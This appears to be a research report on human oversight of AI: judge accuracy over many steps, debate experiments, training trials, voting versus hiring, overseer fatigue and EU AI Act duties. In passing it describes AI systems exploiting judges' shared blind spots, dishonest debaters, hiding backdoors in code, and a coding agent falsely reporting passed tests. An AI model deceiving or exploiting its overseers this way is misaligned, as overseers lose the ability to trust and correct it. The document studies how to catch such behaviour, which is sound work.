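Small gains in a judge's accuracy can add up when a task has many steps. Suppose the judge must approve each step, and the final result is reliable only if every verdict is right. If errors are independent, the chance that every verdict is right is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

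| Accuracy per step | Ten steps all right | A hundred steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 95.6% | 64% | 1.1% |
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising a judge's accuracy on each step from 95% to 96% raises the chance of a sound ten-step result from 60% to 66%. The 95.6% row shows roughly what the average gain from debiasing training would do for a judge who started at 95%, using the earlier assumption about how much people differ. This is a real benefit for a short course, but over a hundred steps failure is almost certain with or without the training.

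Judges would have to be very accurate for this arithmetic to help them. At the 58% accuracy that people reached after a debate, a judge would get ten verdicts all right about 0.4% of the time. Debate partly avoids the problem because the judge decides only the disputed step. When someone splits a task into parts, a mistake in any part can make the result wrong unless a later check catches it.

Using more judges could help much more than training them. If three people who are each right 95% of the time vote on every step, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and a ten-step result is sound 93% of the time. This assumes that they make different mistakes. If two of each judge's five percentage points of error come from a shared blind spot, the ten-step result is sound only 79% of the time. Voudouris similarly argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries in debates help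 when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

Blind spots are especially dangerous because, as Voudouris argues, debaters can steer an argument towards them. In the table, errors are random, but an AI system that learns from its judges' verdicts may find the 4% of steps they misjudge and use them repeatedly. A course that raised average accuracy from 95% to 96% would then achieve little unless it happened to remove the weakness the system was exploiting.

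Judges also have to keep up with improving systems. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled this with four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, hiding a backdoor in code, and a wargame. They measured the gap between overseer and system with Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. For a given gap, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four games as the system became stronger.

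The ordinary Elo formula gives an idea of how quickly an advantage from training could disappear, though the games in the study don't have to follow it exactly:

weaker side's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

An overseer who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time. If training added 50 points, the overseer would win 30% of the time, but a 50-point improvement in the system would bring that back to 24%. If the system improved by 200 points instead, a trained overseer would win 12% of the time and an untrained one 9%.

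One result from the debate game is more favourable to training. Recchia and colleagues report that more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters made no difference. But the judges were AI models, and the questions stayed equally difficult, whereas in practice people will use stronger systems for harder questions. The better judges may therefore have just known more of the answers.

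### A trial of training for judges

The experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues compared different kinds of help for judges, but neither group randomly assigned judges to training or no training. The first study by Recchia and colleagues did include a tutorial, which took a median of 18 minutes and taught methods such as restarting the conversation and rephrasing questions to the model. Everyone took it, so we can't tell from the results whether it helped.

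A proper trial would randomly assign people to a course in judging debates or to another course of similar length and appeal. People in the judging course would practice on debates with known answers, and after each mistake a teacher would show them where the argument failed. The course could also teach rules that make deception harder. For instance, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses an AI judge of mathematics instructed to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. The judge then doesn't need to know whether the result exists.

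Irving and Askell set out several conditions for the test debates. The researchers must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, and the judge should be able to check at least some facts. Written transcripts would remove clues such as a nervous voice, which an AI liar wouldn't give. The debaters must also be practised at winning, since honest debaters might otherwise win only because the liars were bad at lying.

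Some of the test debates should cover subjects that the course left out, and a second test several months later would show whether the skill lasts. Judges should also answer some questions after seeing only the model's answer. If people who see a debate do no better than people who just accept the model's answer, the debate isn't helping. Scoring judges separately on true and false answers would show whether the course had improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious.

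After that, the researchers should retrain the dishonest debater against the people who took the course. It would then learn to exploit any weaknesses the course had left. *Can we trust the judge?* describes a similar suggestion by Buhl and colleagues, to train one debater while the other stays fixed, so that the debater being trained learns to expose flaws a human judge might miss. If the judges kept their advantage against the retrained debater, the course would be worth much more than one that produced an equal gain only against debaters who had never adapted to it.

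Such a trial would normally need about 230 people per group to detect an effect of 0.26, but chance also affects each judge's score. Suppose every judge sees 40 debates and gets about 70% right, and their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. Chance would then add about as much variation again, so the trial would need roughly 480 people per group. At five minutes per debate, the first test alone would take the two groups a total of 3,200 hours.

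## How should human supervisors be chosen, trained and organised?

An employer could spend its oversight budget on training, hiring better overseers, having several people judge each case, or redesigning the job. Trials of training rarely include the other options, so comparing them with training requires some calculation.

### Three judges or one better judge

Suppose three people each judge cases correctly 70% of the time, make independent mistakes, and vote. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

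0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Real judges share some of their mistakes, perhaps because they learned the same methods or misread the same ambiguous log. A simple way to represent this is to assume that all three reach the same verdict on some share of cases, c, and judge the rest independently. (The correlation between any two judges' results is then also c.) The majority's accuracy becomes:

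accuracy = c × 70% + (1 − c) × 78.4%

The table's last column shows how large an effect a course would need for one trained judge to match the three untrained ones. It assumes that d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 between individuals, as before, and that judges do equally well on faulty and sound cases.

| Correlation between judges (c) | Majority is right | Training effect needed to match it |
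|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 72.1% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0 |

A course would need about four times the average effect of debiasing training to match three independent judges. If the correlation between judges is 0.75, an average debiasing course helps as much as adding two judges.

Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that the correlation between raters' errors depends heavily on the task. On factual questions, single raters were right 71% of the time and committees of three 80%, which is what independent errors would produce. On whether a robot should refuse an instruction, single raters were right 83% of the time and committees 85%, whereas independent errors would have given committees 92%. Voting can also lower accuracy. On cases where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent judges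 would be right 35% of the time.

Adding people can also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues examined how people might oversee an AI hiring system and found this risk in an arrangement with two official overseers. Judges should therefore record their verdicts before they talk to each other, and the employer should track each judge's accuracy.

### The same time spent in different ways

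Three judges also take more staff time than one. Suppose an employer has enough staff time for 10,000 ten-minute reviews, roughly one person's working year. It could spend a day of that time on a training course, or pay ten applicants to judge 40 test cases each and hire the best one. Or it could have two people judge every case and call in a third only when they disagree. This gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three, with an average of 2.42 reviews per case instead of three.

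| Use of the time | Cases checked in the year | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained judge per case | 10,000 | 70% |
| The same, after a one-day course with an effect of 0.26 | 9,950 | 72% |
| One judge per case, the best of ten applicants | 9,600 | 78% |
| Two judges and a tie-breaker, independent errors | 4,130 | 78% |
| Two judges and a tie-breaker, errors correlated at 0.5 | 4,520 | 74% |

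Selection does well here because a good hire improves every verdict, while the employer pays for the test only once. The result assumes that test scores correlate at 0.65 with later accuracy, as forecasters' accuracy did from one year to the next in the Good Judgment Project. A test of 40 realistic cases might come close to that correlation. If the employer instead used a numeracy test with a correlation of 0.25, the figure Recchia and colleagues found for people questioning an AI model, the top scorer among ten applicants would be right only 73% of the time. Years of experience could be an even worse guide, since Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience predicted accuracy.

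Voting more than halves the number of cases people can check, so it best suits a small number of important decisions. Training adds the least accuracy but costs almost nothing, and an employer can combine it with the other two. A majority vote of three trained judges with independent errors would be right 81% of the time. However, a course that teaches everyone to look for the same things might lead them to make the same mistakes. If it raised the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.3, their majority vote would be no more accurate than before the course.

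### Conditions that a course can't provide

Some overseers fail because of how their employer has arranged the work. Gaube and colleagues developed a framework for effective oversight at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In their framework, monitoring requires overseers to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a workable action to take.

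When a coding agent falsely reports passing its tests, a course can help the overseer notice that the log contains no test run. The overseer also needs access to the log, permission to block the release, and enough time before the release goes out, which a course can't provide.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. In Gaube and colleagues' medical example, a radiologist corrects an AI system's report on one patient. Developers look for problems across many patients and retrain the system if necessary, while a compliance officer can use patients' reports to insist on retraining. If a fault keeps recurring, communication between these layers may matter more than any one overseer's skill. At the 26% detection rate from the earlier worked example, a fault that appears ten times has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, assuming each appearance is an independent chance to catch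 it. The developers can then remove the fault for everyone, but only if the person who caught it can tell them.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This helped them spot unclear responsibilities and missing support. They didn't measure whether overseers caught more errors as a result, so the framework is best used as a checklist.

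### Overseers who redid the work

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* show how easily overseers can misunderstand their job. Four groups of three people, all with experience of marking in psychology or computer science, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they didn't have time to mark everything again, but most of them started to. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

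The participants knew they were supposed to oversee the system. One said they had "reverted to old habits" because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam. Another thought the change of role would have been easier with more information about the AI. The participants also disagreed about who was responsible for the final marks.

Two groups designed interfaces without the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it encouraged people to go through every answer. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them. Every group wanted ways to sort or filter the answers, and some suggested starting with those where the AI was least confident.

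Sorting helps only if people choose the right cases to check. Some participants wanted to check answers with full marks or none, where they guessed the AI would do worst. Others preferred whichever answers were easiest or most fun. One looked for students who had failed because the AI was too strict. This participant had a better experience than the rest of the group, but that approach would never find marks that were too generous. The researchers analysed what people did and said but didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, so we don't know whether the new designs would improve oversight or just make it more pleasant.

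Redoing the work is sometimes useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people sometimes record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. An overseer with 20 minutes to check 82 answers can't do this for all of them, but could do it for a random sample of ten if marking each answer properly takes two minutes. If one in ten of the AI's marks were wrong, a sample of ten would include at least one error about two times in three.

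### Keeping the overseers of agents alert

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People get tired of approving requests, and they lose skills they no longer practise. If this is right, the benefit of a course could fade even for people who remember everything it taught them.

The paper's proposals include self-monitoring training, which teaches people to notice when their attention is slipping. It also recommends enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks between several people, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. Employers should make sure that overseers know enough about the work to judge it and don't personally benefit from approving it.

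This is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it ends by calling for research to evaluate such measures. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Measure | Closest evidence | Does it come from people overseeing AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching expertise to the work | Better programmers fixed more of an agent's hidden defects, but experience didn't predict accuracy in judging AI-written assertions | Yes, but only as correlations |
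| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Research on people who receive advice from machines | Partly |
| Breaks | Laboratory tests of watching for rare signals | No |
| Self-monitoring training | Meditation retreats after which people's minds wandered less | No |
| Shifts | The fall in detection during long laboratory watches | No |
| Rotation | Studies of skills lost through automation | No |

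Breaks cost employers little and the laboratory evidence for them is fairly good, so there is little reason to wait for a trial with overseers. Rotation, in which overseers spend some days doing the underlying work without AI, is harder to justify without a trial. If they spent one day in ten this way, they would review 10% fewer cases, so they would catch more faults overall only if their detection rate would otherwise have dropped from 26% to below about 23%. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly overseers lose skill. The days without AI would at least produce useful work.

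The paper also suggests looking for signs of fatigue in how people review. Someone who spends less and less time on each case but approves just as many may have stopped paying attention. But they may also have become faster, or the agent may have improved. Planting known errors in the work can help distinguish these explanations, because an attentive reviewer should still catch them. The paper warns that employers could use such monitoring to judge employees' performance, and that reviewers may change their behaviour to look good on the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave the page open for longer.

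Some of these measures have an advantage over training because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. For example, a scheduled break happens even if a tired overseer forgets to check how tired they are.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. *Article 14*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires companies to design and supply the systems so that overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias.

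Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

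Article 14 may also end up applying less widely than Article 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a new clause that lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products, where other product laws protect people at least as well. The clause doesn't cover Article 26, which contains the duty to appoint trained overseers.

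Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to companies that supply or use AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the amendment, they have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level" for any individual. One reason lawmakers gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies. Most coding agents probably don't count as high-risk, so this weaker duty may be the only one of the three that covers developers who oversee them.

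The law requires awareness of automation bias, but the earlier experiments with pilots and doctors provide little evidence that awareness prevents errors. A company could therefore teach its overseers about automation bias, record their attendance, and still have overseers who miss most faults.

None of the three articles specifies what share of faults an overseer must catch. A conscientious employer could fill this gap by testing for "competence" with realistic cases. Authority and support are easier to provide, since an employer can give an overseer the power to stop a system without waiting for research on training.

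For one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 requires a second person as well as training. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Unlike in a majority vote, either person can block the match. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, adding the second person cuts the share of false matches that get through from 30% to 9%, but also cuts the share of true matches confirmed from 70% to 49%. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, almost 20% of false matches get through.
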